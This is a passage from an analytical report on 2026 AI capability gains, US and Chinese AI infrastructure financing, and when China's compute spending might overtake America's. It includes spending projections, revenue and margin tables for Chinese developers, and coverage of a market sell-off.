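The best models have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, scores about 152 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 eleven months later. That gain of about 22 points is nearly three times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI puts at about eight points.

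The change was even larger on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

AI also began to solve famous problems in mathematics. In the December 2026 LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. According to Live Science, OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. This result suggests that developers can still turn large amounts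 of compute into new abilities.

These results are hard to reconcile with a plateau in 2025 or 2026. They are weaker evidence about what the next tenfold increase in compute will bring. Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check a model's proofs and give it feedback on whether they worked. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 will also stop rising soon, whether or not AI keeps improving, because no model can score more than 100%.

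### What could still slow scaling

AI progress could slow without reaching a plateau if developers could no longer increase their compute as quickly as they have. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the effect on time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while developers' research and training compute also grew at a steady rate. In the paper's model the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute grew half as fast, time horizon would also grow half as fast.

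OpenAI's own spending forecasts imply that the growth of compute will slow from about 2028. Using those forecasts, the model projects that agents able to complete a month-long task half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents able to do so 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the earlier trend suggests.

To check the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, each increase lengthened the time horizon by roughly the same proportion. Returns levelled off slightly among the largest models, perhaps partly because Meta trained its larger models on the same amount of text as its smaller ones. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the comparison decisive because it covers only two model families.

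The model also leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the speedup so far as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years. Leading companies can run more copies of better models to do research, so their lead could grow even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

Training data might also run short. Pilz and colleagues cited a forecast that developers could exhaust the supply of high-quality text by 2026 if their use of it kept growing. Models kept improving in 2026 anyway. Besides text written by people, developers can now train models on text from other models and on problems that the models solve by trial and error. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that these methods could make their forecast of convergence wrong, since a model that learns this way isn't limited to imitating people.

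Chips and electricity are more immediate limits, and developers have to keep paying for both. Fogelson and colleagues note that spending on compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it, as it had up to mid-2026.

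## How far would US investment have to fall for the lead to change?

US spending on AI infrastructure would have to fall by about three-quarters from its 2026 level to match what China is likely to spend in 2027. The United States would still have far more compute at that point, because the chips its companies have already bought would keep working. It would lose that lead only if the slump lasted for years while China kept building.

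### Who pays for American AI

Most of the money comes from the hyperscalers, which until recently paid for data centres with cash from their older businesses and had plenty left over. *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 report by the American research firm Rhodium Group, puts the combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent, Alphabet, at $191 billion in 2025 and $14 billion in the first half of 2026. At the 2025 pace, the six-month total would have been about $95 billion.

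The same five companies borrowed $163 billion more than they repaid in the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. Most of the money came from long-term bonds. Rhodium concludes that the American boom now depends on the bond market and on private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks).

The boom depends on lenders more to keep growing than to stay at its present size. Cash from the five companies' operations still covered everything they spent on chips and buildings, leaving $14 billion of free cash flow. That margin has since shrunk. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, a running tally of the companies' spending, finds that Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Over the previous 12 months, those three and Microsoft together had $62 billion of free cash flow, down from $209 billion a year earlier. If bond investors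 stopped lending, these companies would have to stop raising their spending and might have to trim it, but they could still spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

Neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that rent out AI chips, have no advertising or shopping business to fund their data centres, so they have to borrow to build. Hyperscalers also rent data centres that other companies have borrowed to build. The credit-rating agency Moody's, in a report summarised by Caixin Global, counts about $1.2 trillion of data centre lease commitments at the six largest American companies. More than $820 billion of that is for leases that have not yet begun.

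Suppliers can support borrowing without lending anything themselves, as Nvidia has done for OpenAI's data centre in Ohio. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build the site, and OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. Lenders may doubt that a young company can keep paying rent into the late 2040s, so Nvidia has promised up to $105 billion in case it can't. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, explains the order of events:

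1. OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent.
2. SB Energy tries to find another tenant at the same price.
3. If it can't, it tries to sell.
4. Nvidia pays the difference between what SB Energy recovers and the value that Nvidia guaranteed.
5. OpenAI owes Nvidia that money.

If Nvidia had guaranteed a building at $10 billion and SB Energy could sell it for only $6 billion, Nvidia would pay the $4 billion difference. If OpenAI were insolvent, it might never repay Nvidia. The arrangement works best if OpenAI fails alone, because another developer would probably want the site. In a general slump, tenants and buyers would both be scarce, and Nvidia would have to pay more.

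In return, Nvidia will be the only chip supplier for the first phase, which could bring it as much as $200 billion in revenue, according to Rooprai and Bautzer (2026), in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*. But Nvidia had considered guaranteeing about $250 billion, and when the press reported this in July, its shares fell by about 4.5% at one point, according to Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*. Nvidia has also agreed with six financial firms, including BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and KKR, to set up financing platforms that would raise more than $500 billion from other investors over time.

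Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also sell shares. OpenAI reported a $122 billion fundraising round in March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Selling shares creates no debt, but it depends heavily on investor sentiment.

### The autumn sell-off

That mood changed in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of mostly technology shares, reached a record on 6 October. On 5 November it entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the broader S&P 500 lost 4.4% that day, after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centres. Investors were already worried about higher interest rates and the return on AI spending.

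Shares in the companies with the least cash of their own fell the most. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), written during that day's trading, reports that CoreWeave was down 12% and Nebius 15%, while Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft were down only 2% to 2.5%. CoreWeave and Nebius had both lost at least half their value in a month, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default had reached a record high.

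Shares fell again on 4 December, and the Nasdaq closed at 24,187. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) says that Nvidia was reportedly about to miss a deadline for filing its quarterly accounts, and that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, no higher than two months before and nearly 20% below its target. Most shares outside technology rose that day, according to AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026), so investors were turning away from AI in particular. Borrowing was also expensive, with ten-year US government bonds yielding about 5% and traders expecting the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates the following week.

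Yet Anthropic completed the largest share offering in history during this period. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock. Together, these sales come to about $107 billion, roughly three-quarters of what Rhodium expects Chinese companies to spend on AI infrastructure in all of 2026. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) notes that the shares made that gain on their first day of trading, while the main US indexes fell to seven-month lows.

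Investors seem to have become choosier about AI without abandoning it. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 13 times as much as a year earlier, while OpenAI's had stalled by the end of November. OpenAI plans to list its own shares in 2027, and investors may be less eager to buy them.

Spending plans for 2027 were still rising when the companies last reported. At the end of October, Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" than the $220 billion it had planned for 2026, and Google expected a significant increase on its $195–205 billion. Fitzgerald puts the 2026 plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion and thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. Moody's thinks the six largest companies could spend nearly that much. In August, Nvidia predicted 70% sales growth for its 2028 financial year, which covers most of 2027 (Estrada,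 2026).

All these forecasts date from before 5 November. The hyperscalers' next results, due early in 2027, should give better evidence of whether the sell-off has changed their plans.

### What a correction would cut

Falling share prices don't take chips away from researchers. They make it harder to raise money, and the effects reach research slowly and unevenly.

New construction by companies that depend on borrowing is likely to be cut first. By early November Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some data centre projects from Nebius and two similar companies. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the American capacity due in 2028. The loss would not affect researchers until 2028, when the new chips failed to arrive.

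The hyperscalers might cut AI spending before they have to. On 14 September, Nvidia's shares fell by more than 3% while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) explains that investors were separating companies that need AI spending to continue from companies that could profit by cutting it. A hyperscaler that halved its data centre budget might therefore see its share price rise.

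Cash reserves and existing contracts would slow such a cut. Moody's thinks the American companies have enough cash and securities to absorb high spending for 12 to 24 months without much damage to their credit. They have also promised much of the money already. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in leases that had not started and other obligations. A company can renegotiate some contracts and pay to leave others, but it can't get out of commitments of that size in a year.

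Developers would have to divide their remaining compute between serving paying customers, serving people who pay little or nothing, and running experiments and training new models. A developer short of cash would protect service to paying customers because they bring in money. It could more easily limit loss-making products such as Meta's personal agent, Muse, which takes so much compute to run that Meta is counting on a tenfold improvement in efficiency to make it profitable. Developers would probably cut long-shot experiments before work on the next model, since a developer whose model falls behind soon loses the customers who pay for everything else.

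A correction could also make research cheaper. The stress tests that Cytera proposes for banks include a fall in the price of renting AI chips, which would hurt the chips' owners but help those who rent them. If a developer halved its budget for renting chips and the rental price also halved, it could run as many experiments as before.

Staff who leave a weak company may end up at a stronger one nearby. Nvidia licensed the technology of the chip designer Groq and hired most of its team. When Groq raised money again in August 2026, investors valued it at $3.5 billion, about half its value 11 months earlier (Smalera, 2026, *Nvidia Guaranteed Up to $105B on OpenAI's Ohio Lease*). Groq's owners had lost money on paper, but most of its engineers had moved to a richer American company.

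Mergers can save a whole laboratory. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, became part of SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling shares in June. Google DeepMind and Meta's researchers already belong to rich companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have no rich parent company, but a hyperscaler might buy either if the price fell far enough, and the government might also step in. Some research would still be lost, because a merged company may drop one team's approach and some researchers may go abroad.

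If a US AI company went bankrupt, its creditors would sell or rent its chips to others who could use them, and export controls make an American buyer more likely than a Chinese one. Halving US investment would therefore cut American research by much less than half at first. The loss would grow as the chips aged and nobody replaced them.

### Working out when China would overtake

Rhodium puts American data centre investment at about $800 billion in 2026. It expects the Chinese companies it surveyed to spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and $193 billion in 2027. To equal that 2027 figure, American spending would have to fall by 76%:

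1 − 193/800 = 0.76

The whole American industry would then be spending less than Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent in 2024, which was about $250 billion by Fitzgerald's figures. If American spending first rose to $1 trillion, as the companies' plans imply, it would have to fall by 81% from there.

These totals are only roughly comparable. Companies' capital expenditure includes things other than AI. Of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, for example, $51 billion went to its cloud business. Forecasts for China also differ. Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to spend $140–165 billion a year in both 2026 and 2027, which leaves American spending about six times as high. Rhodium's figures show China gaining faster. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies,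 cites Rhodium's estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much as Chinese ones in 2025. In Rhodium's 2026 figures the ratio is below six, even though American spending has risen sharply.

Matching a rival's spending for one year would not match the equipment it has built up. A simple way to follow the equipment is to assume that it loses a quarter of its value each year, mostly because newer chips outclass it:

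equipment this year = 0.75 × equipment last year + spending this year

Suppose a slump halves American spending to $400 billion in 2027, and spending stays at that level while China's grows by 39% a year, the rate Rhodium forecasts for 2027. Both countries start with only what they bought in 2026. The figures are in billions of dollars.

| Year | US spending | China spending | US equipment | China equipment |
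|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 800 | 139 | 800 | 139 |
| 2027 | 400 | 193 | 1,000 | 297 |
| 2028 | 400 | 268 | 1,150 | 491 |
| 2029 | 400 | 373 | 1,263 | 741 |
| 2030 | 400 | 518 | 1,347 | 1,074 |
| 2031 | 400 | 720 | 1,410 | 1,526 |

China spends more each year than the United States from 2030 and has more equipment from 2031. The US stock of equipment keeps growing throughout, because $400 billion a year more than replaces what is lost to ageing.

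The dates change if one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | China spends more from | China has more equipment from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2030 | 2031 |
| China's spending grows 18% a year after 2027 | 2032 | 2034 |
| US spending returns to $800 billion in 2029 | 2032 | 2033 |
| US spending never falls below $800 billion | 2032 | 2033 |

An 18% growth rate is about the fastest consistent with Moody's range between 2026 and 2027. It delays China's lead in equipment by three years, more than any other change in the table. A two-year American slump followed by a full recovery does not change the dates. Permanently halving American spending brings China's lead in equipment forward by only two years.

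So the forecast of a Chinese lead depends mainly on China's growth. If their spending grew by 39% a year, Chinese companies would spend $1 trillion in 2032, about seven times as much as in 2026. But Rhodium forecasts that rate for only one year, and Chinese companies are already short of cash. An American slump could slow their spending growth further. Asian markets fell by up to 4% the morning after US indexes hit seven-month lows on 19 November. If American spending kept growing too, as the companies planned in October, China would need many more years to catch up.

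Counting investment only from 2026 also favours China, because most of the older equipment is American. If the United States began with an extra $500 billion of older equipment, China would take the lead in 2032 instead of 2031.

### Why money is not compute

A dollar builds more data centre capacity in China than in the United States, partly because land and construction are cheaper there, according to Moody's. At the end of 2025 the United States had 52 gigawatts of capacity and China had 28, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures cited by Moody's. The United States therefore had less than twice China's capacity, a much smaller gap than in spending. The IEA expects 100 gigawatts in the United States and 67 in China by 2030. China's capacity would grow faster in percentage terms, but the absolute gap would widen from 24 gigawatts to 33.

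A data centre's capacity in gigawatts is the amount of electricity it can use, which is a poor guide to how much AI work its chips can do. These totals also include data centres that store files and run ordinary websites. The US has about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China, because American companies can buy the best chips and Chinese companies mostly can't.

Chips also take up more of the budget than buildings do. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of Google's investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, and 35% on data centres. Suppose a Chinese company could build its data centres for half the American price but had to spend twice as much on chips to get the same computing power. For computing power that costs an American company $100, the Chinese company would pay $17.50 for the building and $130 for the chips, or $147.50 in total.

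At that exchange rate, China's $193 billion in 2027 would buy as much compute as $131 billion spent in the United States. American spending would have to fall by 84%, instead of 76%, to match it. In the first table, China's equipment would roughly match America's at the end of 2032, a year later than before. The doubled chip cost is illustrative, and better Chinese chips or looser export controls would reduce it. But cheaper buildings alone could not offset it. Even if the buildings cost nothing, the Chinese company would still pay $130 for what costs its American rival $100.

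## Can Chinese AI companies pay for research from what they earn?

China's independent AI developers can't yet pay for their research from what they earn. The country's largest technology companies can, because their older businesses bring in far more than AI does, but AI spending now takes up nearly all the cash those businesses produce. A developer that can cover its own costs can continue its research after investors leave. So whether Chinese research would shrink less than American research in a slump depends partly on which developers earn enough to fund their own work.

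### What Rhodium counted

Most of the evidence comes from the same Rhodium Group report as the forecasts of Chinese spending. Rhodium surveyed 13 companies, nearly all of them listed on a stock exchange:

- the hyperscalers Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu
- the equipment maker Huawei and the telecoms companies China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom
- the AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax
- the data centre operators GDS, VNET, RangeIDC and Aofei

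Rhodium estimated spending from the plans that big companies have described to investors. On that basis, it forecasts AI capital expenditure of 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, 103% more than in 2025. The forecast evidently covers more companies than the 13 in the survey, because ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, isn't one of the 13 but adds more to the 2026 increase than any other company. Companies can also fall short of their plans, as Tencent did in 2025, when its spending fell because it couldn't get enough AI chips.

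The revenue estimate covers a different group of seven developers, according to iFeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Rhodium estimated each developer's recurring revenue from a recent month between March and August 2026.

| Developer | Annual recurring revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | 4.0 |
| Alibaba | 2.4 |
| Zhipu | 1.6 |
| Moonshot | 1.0 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 |
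| DeepSeek | 0.5 |
| Kuaishou (the remainder) | 0.4 |
| **All seven** | **10.7** |
| OpenAI | 40 |
| Anthropic | 65 |

The seven Chinese developers together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures for individual companies are rough. For example, China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gives $1.8 billion for Zhipu. A yearly rate also overstates a fast-growing company's revenue for the year. Zhipu's yearly rate was only $74 million in January, so its actual revenue for 2026 will be well below $1.6 billion.

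The seven developers' revenue of $10.7 billion is less than 8% of the $139 billion that Chinese companies will spend on AI infrastructure this year. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic's $105 billion is only 13% of the $800 billion of data centre investment. Both percentages compare one year's income with spending on equipment that will last for several years. If Chinese companies spread the $139 billion over five years, it would come to about $28 billion a year, and the seven developers' revenue would cover 38% of it. Some of the equipment will also serve other customers, whose payments aren't in the $10.7 billion.

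Still, Logan Wright, who wrote the report with Endeavour Tian, told The New York Times that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" than chips in holding China back in the long run (Stan, 2026, *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn*).

### After the running costs

A developer's gross margin is the share of revenue it has left for research and other expenses after paying for the computers that serve its customers. iFeng reports that Rhodium estimates company-wide gross margins of about 65% at Anthropic, 45% at DeepSeek in July, and 26% at Zhipu and 18% at MiniMax in the first half of 2026.

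If all seven Chinese developers had DeepSeek's margin, together they would have $4.8 billion a year for research, office staff, marketing and everything else. With MiniMax's margin, they would have $1.9 billion. Anthropic alone would have about $42 billion, almost nine times the DeepSeek-margin total, although its revenue is only six times their combined revenue.

MiniMax's revenue almost quadrupled to $116.6 million in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). The company had $20.8 million left after running costs, but spent $296.9 million on research and development in the same six months. Customers therefore paid for about 7% of the research, and investors paid for nearly all the rest. At the same margin, MiniMax would have needed about 14 times as much revenue to cover its research.

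A developer can lose this much money even if it makes a profit on each request. DeepSeek's gross margin on its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, was reportedly about 83% in July, close to Anthropic's 80% or more. DeepSeek's company-wide margin is lower, probably because it also runs a free chatbot. These margins don't include the cost of training the next model, and developers have to keep training new ones because a model that falls behind doesn't stay profitable for long. Growth can also make the shortage of money worse for a while. MiniMax's customers used 20 times as many tokens in July as in January, and the company had to pay for the extra computing as well as for new training.

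### How the companies make money

American developers mostly sell subscriptions to consumers and API access to businesses. Chinese customers are used to free services, so Chinese companies have looked for other sources of income. *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账* (2026), a Chinese account of the Rhodium report published by Huxiu, describes several of these sources.

Alibaba gives away its Qwen models and charges for the cloud computing that customers need to run them, but Chinese cloud services make little profit. Alibaba's cloud business had a profit margin of 10% in the first half of 2026, before interest, tax and certain accounting charges. The comparable figures were 39% at Amazon's cloud business and 34% at Google's. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, thinks 20% is possible, which would still be well below Amazon's and Google's margins.

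ByteDance makes most of its money from advertising and shopping. Its chatbot, Doubao, has more than 200 million users a day but takes in less than a million yuan ($150,000) a day, mostly in commission on things people buy. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, takes in more than a thousand times as much from advertising, with about four times as many users. At that rate, Doubao would account for little more than 1% of ByteDance's $4 billion in recurring AI revenue. Much of the rest presumably comes from businesses that use its models through its cloud service, Volcano Engine, which has almost half of the Chinese public-cloud market for language models, measured in tokens. ByteDance also puts its video model, Seedance, into Douyin, where better videos can bring in more viewers and advertising.

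Tencent is missing from the revenue table, although AI probably earns it a great deal. Its advertising revenue rose by 22% to 43.6 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, and the company credited AI with making advertisements in its messaging app, WeChat, more effective and more valuable. Suppose a shoe shop pays Tencent for each click on its advertisement. If a better model shows the advertisement to people who are more likely to want shoes, Tencent earns more from showing it the same number of times, but the extra income is recorded as advertising revenue rather than AI revenue.

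Tencent's advertising revenue rose 22% to 43.6 billion yuan, about 7.9 billion yuan more than in the same quarter a year earlier. If AI caused half of that increase, it added about $2.3 billion a year, nearly as much as Alibaba's recurring revenue from AI. Tencent doesn't say how much of the rise came from AI, and it may just have shown more advertisements. Still, the $10.7 billion figure understates what AI earns for Chinese companies, perhaps by several billion dollars. American figures are understated in the same way, because Google and Meta also use AI to sell advertising.

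Subscriptions bring in less. Around May, ByteDance tested Doubao plans at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month, and users immediately worried that the company would make the free version worse.

The last route is to sell abroad. By November 2025 this was already "the default strategy" for Chinese start-ups that make AI applications, according to The Star's *Chinese AI app startups lag behind US peers in making money* (2025). Moonshot has earned more than half its revenue abroad since the end of 2025, and MiniMax earned 61% of its revenue abroad in the first half of 2026. At Kling, the video generator owned by the short-video company Kuaishou, foreign customers provided 75% of recurring revenue in March.

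These developers have the least cash of their own and are among those that depend most on customers outside China, so a foreign slump would affect them directly. If American software companies had to cut their budgets, some might switch to Moonshot to save money, while others might stop buying AI services or go out of business. Foreign governments could also restrict Chinese models.

### When other companies sell the model

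Open-weight models can become popular without earning their developers much. A cloud company can download the weights, run the model on its own computers and charge customers for access. Rhodium found that these companies usually pay the developer no licence fee. On OpenRouter, a marketplace, customers can choose among companies offering the same model. In one 24-hour period in September, services other than Zhipu's own handled about 75% of the tokens for its GLM-5 model there, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026).

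Zhipu tried to win such customers back by halving its prices for two weeks when it released GLM-5.3 Flash in August. Stan reports that by November about 20 other companies were selling the same model for less than Zhipu charged. They could charge less because they had not paid to train it.

Moonshot has instead been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from selling Kimi K3. Moonshot's bargaining position is fairly strong because most businesses need a large cloud company to run K3. But when Huxiu's account of the Rhodium report appeared in November, the companies had not agreed on the percentage, access to data or how Moonshot could check the number of tokens sold. A similar deal with a Chinese cloud company would help Moonshot but would only move money from one Chinese company to another.

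### Price wars and price rises

China's use of AI grew from 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026, according to official figures. Revenue has grown far less because companies have competed on price. Even after price increases this year, most leading Chinese models complete a standard task for 4 to 50 cents, compared with $2–4 for the most capable version of Claude.

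Margins have fallen as sales have risen. Zhipu's dropped from 41% in 2025 to 26% in the first half of 2026, and MiniMax's from 25% to 18%. A software company's margin usually improves as it grows, because another copy of a program costs almost nothing, but an AI developer's computing costs rise with use. Its sales can therefore grow twentyfold and still leave little money for research.

Most Chinese developers and cloud companies have raised prices since the start of 2026. DeepSeek did so in August and began charging more at busy times. Higher prices could help a lot. If a developer with an 18% margin raised its prices by 20% and kept all its customers, its margin would rise to 32% and the money left after running costs would more than double.

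But customers can switch to competitors, including American ones. On 30 July OpenAI cut the API price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80%. When a developer of open-weight models raises its price, it also becomes more profitable for other companies to sell the same model for less.

### Cash from older businesses

The strongest argument that Chinese companies can pay for AI research from what they earn comes from Xiong Wei, an analyst at UBS Securities. In *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely* (Liu, 2025), Xiong says that parent companies fund China's leading AI developers with their own cash. In the third quarter of 2025, capital expenditure by big Chinese cloud companies equalled 50% of their operating cash flow and 10% of their revenue, compared with 71% and 27% at their American counterparts. Xiong saw no sign in China of suppliers investing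 in their own customers, as Nvidia had agreed to do with OpenAI, and considered an AI bubble there unlikely.

Much of that cushion has since disappeared. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan of free cash flow in 2025, according to Rhodium. In the first half of 2026 it was negative 16 billion yuan. Their capital expenditure in that half was 208 billion yuan, so their operations must have produced roughly 192 billion. Capital expenditure had therefore risen from about half of the cash from their operations to slightly more than all of it. The two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same companies, however.

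Part of the fall came from Tencent's AI-related prepayments, which lowered its operating cash flow in the second quarter by about 51 billion yuan and were almost as large as its capital expenditure of 59 billion. Without them, the three companies' combined free cash flow would have been about 35 billion yuan. If Tencent made the payments to secure computing power for later, it may need to spend less in future quarters. But it could also have to keep paying early as long as chips remain scarce.

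The older businesses are under pressure too. Rhodium estimates that 57% of the large cloud companies' revenue in 2025 depended on Chinese consumers, through shopping, entertainment and advertising, and consumer spending has been slowing. Profit in Alibaba's e-commerce group fell by 44% in its 2026 financial year, mostly because of a price war with the delivery and shopping companies JD.com and Meituan. Lee reports in *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* that Alibaba's total net profit fell by 75% in the June quarter while its capital expenditure rose by 75%. Baidu's revenue fell by 4%.

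An American slump wouldn't immediately stop Chinese people from shopping or watching videos, so these companies would keep an income that many AI start-ups lack. But if the slump spread to the Chinese economy, the companies' advertising and shopping income would fall just as outside money was becoming harder to find.

The cash flow figures exclude ByteDance, the biggest contributor to this year's rise in spending. Its advertising income suggests it can pay for a lot of research itself, but it has also been borrowing heavily abroad.

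### DeepSeek

DeepSeek had an unusual source of money, its founder Liang Wenfeng. According to The Information, it relied entirely on his personal wealth until about April 2026. Liang also founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses computer models to trade Chinese shares. In 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he explained that High-Flyer had set up DeepSeek as a separate company because DeepSeek's language models had no direct connection with trading. Liang's money let DeepSeek do research without having to please customers or outside investors, as long as he was willing to pay and High-Flyer did well in the stock market.

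This changed because competing became more expensive. The Information reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed DeepSeek and prompted it to raise $7.4 billion. Liang contributed about 20 billion yuan ($3 billion) of that, more than any other investor, according to the South China Morning Post. DeepSeek has now raised more than $20 billion in total.

According to a leaked transcript of a meeting that Liang held with investors on 20 May, DeepSeek sets its API prices so that a new batch of computers pays for itself in ten months. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that the transcript is genuine, and Huxiu's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026) warns that software produced the text from a recording and may have got names and numbers wrong. At that rate of return, computers that last five years would cost about a sixth of the revenue they bring in, leaving a margin of 83% before electricity and other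 costs, the same as the API margin in Rhodium's report. The newsletter writer Linas considers the pricing rule the most telling check on the transcript.

Liang also said that doubling the price would nearly double revenue because customers would use almost as many tokens. DeepSeek could cover research and all its other costs with recurring revenue of $1 billion, about twice what Rhodium estimates it has. If both claims are right, DeepSeek could cover its costs by doubling its prices, but probably not for long. Liang said that current prices are too low for other companies to make money by hosting DeepSeek's models, and at double the price some of them probably could.

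The $1 billion would also pay only for research at DeepSeek's current scale. "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models available right now," Liang said, according to Stan. DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, roughly a tenth of what the leading American developers had. Even with more money, DeepSeek couldn't buy as many good chips as it wants because of export controls, which also raise the price of the chips that do reach China. Sellers on a Chinese second-hand website were asking nearly $3 million for an Nvidia server, about eight times the American price.

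### Cheaper training

If Chinese companies could train equally good models for much less, they would need less revenue, and they have had good reason to try. In comments from the same meeting, collected in iFeng's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), Liang said that DeepSeek keeps changing the design of its models to make them cheaper to run, and that greater efficiency lets a developer with limited compute train a larger model. A big company can solve the same problem by adding resources.

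The results suggest that this works. Xiong said that Chinese models performed about as well as American ones in 2025, although the leading Chinese internet companies had spent about a tenth as much as their American peers. But the Chinese models were several months behind, and some had learned from American models through distillation, so the comparison understates what Chinese research would cost without a leader to follow. Lee also doubts that greater efficiency can make up for the funding gap indefinitely, because AI agents and robots will need more chips, data centres and electricity.

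Efficiency would help China most if a slump stopped American developers from growing. DeepSeek could then continue on a few hundred million dollars a year and gradually catch up, although going beyond the frontier would cost more.

### The revenue behind one frontier model

Huxiu's article on developers' revenue puts the cost of a new round of competition between frontier models at several billion dollars. Suppose one company's programme, including experiments and the final training run, costs $5 billion a year. The revenue it needs is the cost of the programme divided by its gross margin:

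revenue needed = $5 billion ÷ gross margin

This assumes that every dollar left after running costs goes into the programme.

| Developer | Gross margin | Revenue needed ($ billion) | Compared with current recurring revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 18% | 27.8 | 35 times |
| Zhipu | 26% | 19.2 | 12 times |
| DeepSeek | 45% | 11.1 | 22 times |
| Anthropic | 65% | 7.7 | 0.12 times |

Even with the best of the three Chinese margins, one developer would need more revenue than all seven now have combined. If the programme cost only $2 billion, DeepSeek would need about nine times its current revenue. Zhipu's recurring revenue grew about twentyfold between January and August, so another twelvefold increase is possible, but it would be enough only if Zhipu's margin stopped falling and the cost of a frontier model stopped rising.

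The large technology companies could more easily afford the programme. Five billion dollars is about a sixth of the cash that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together generated from operations in the first half of 2026. Much of the programme's cost would be for the use of chips, and these companies can use chips they have already bought, though they would then have fewer to rent to customers. Alibaba already accepts losses on this scale. Its AI applications division lost 14 billion yuan ($2.1 billion) in the second quarter, and at that rate would lose $5 billion in about seven months.

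## Would public money and share markets carry Chinese AI through a downturn?

Public money would probably keep China building chip factories and data centres through a downturn. It would do much less for AI model developers, which depend on private investors and share sales. Chinese AI shares crashed in the summer and autumn of 2026, before the main American sell-off, and the mainland stock exchanges almost stopped accepting new companies.

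### How a guidance fund works

The Chinese state invests in young companies mainly through government guidance funds. At the end of 2024, 2,178 of these funds had commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion), according to Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, an August 2026 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Commitments are promises to pay, so the funds have less cash than this. Excluding funds that also finance infrastructure, the total is 6.44 trillion yuan, or 62% of what the remaining funds set out to raise.

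A national fund rarely picks companies itself. The planning agency and the finance ministry set up a venture capital fund in 2025 that passes money down in four steps:

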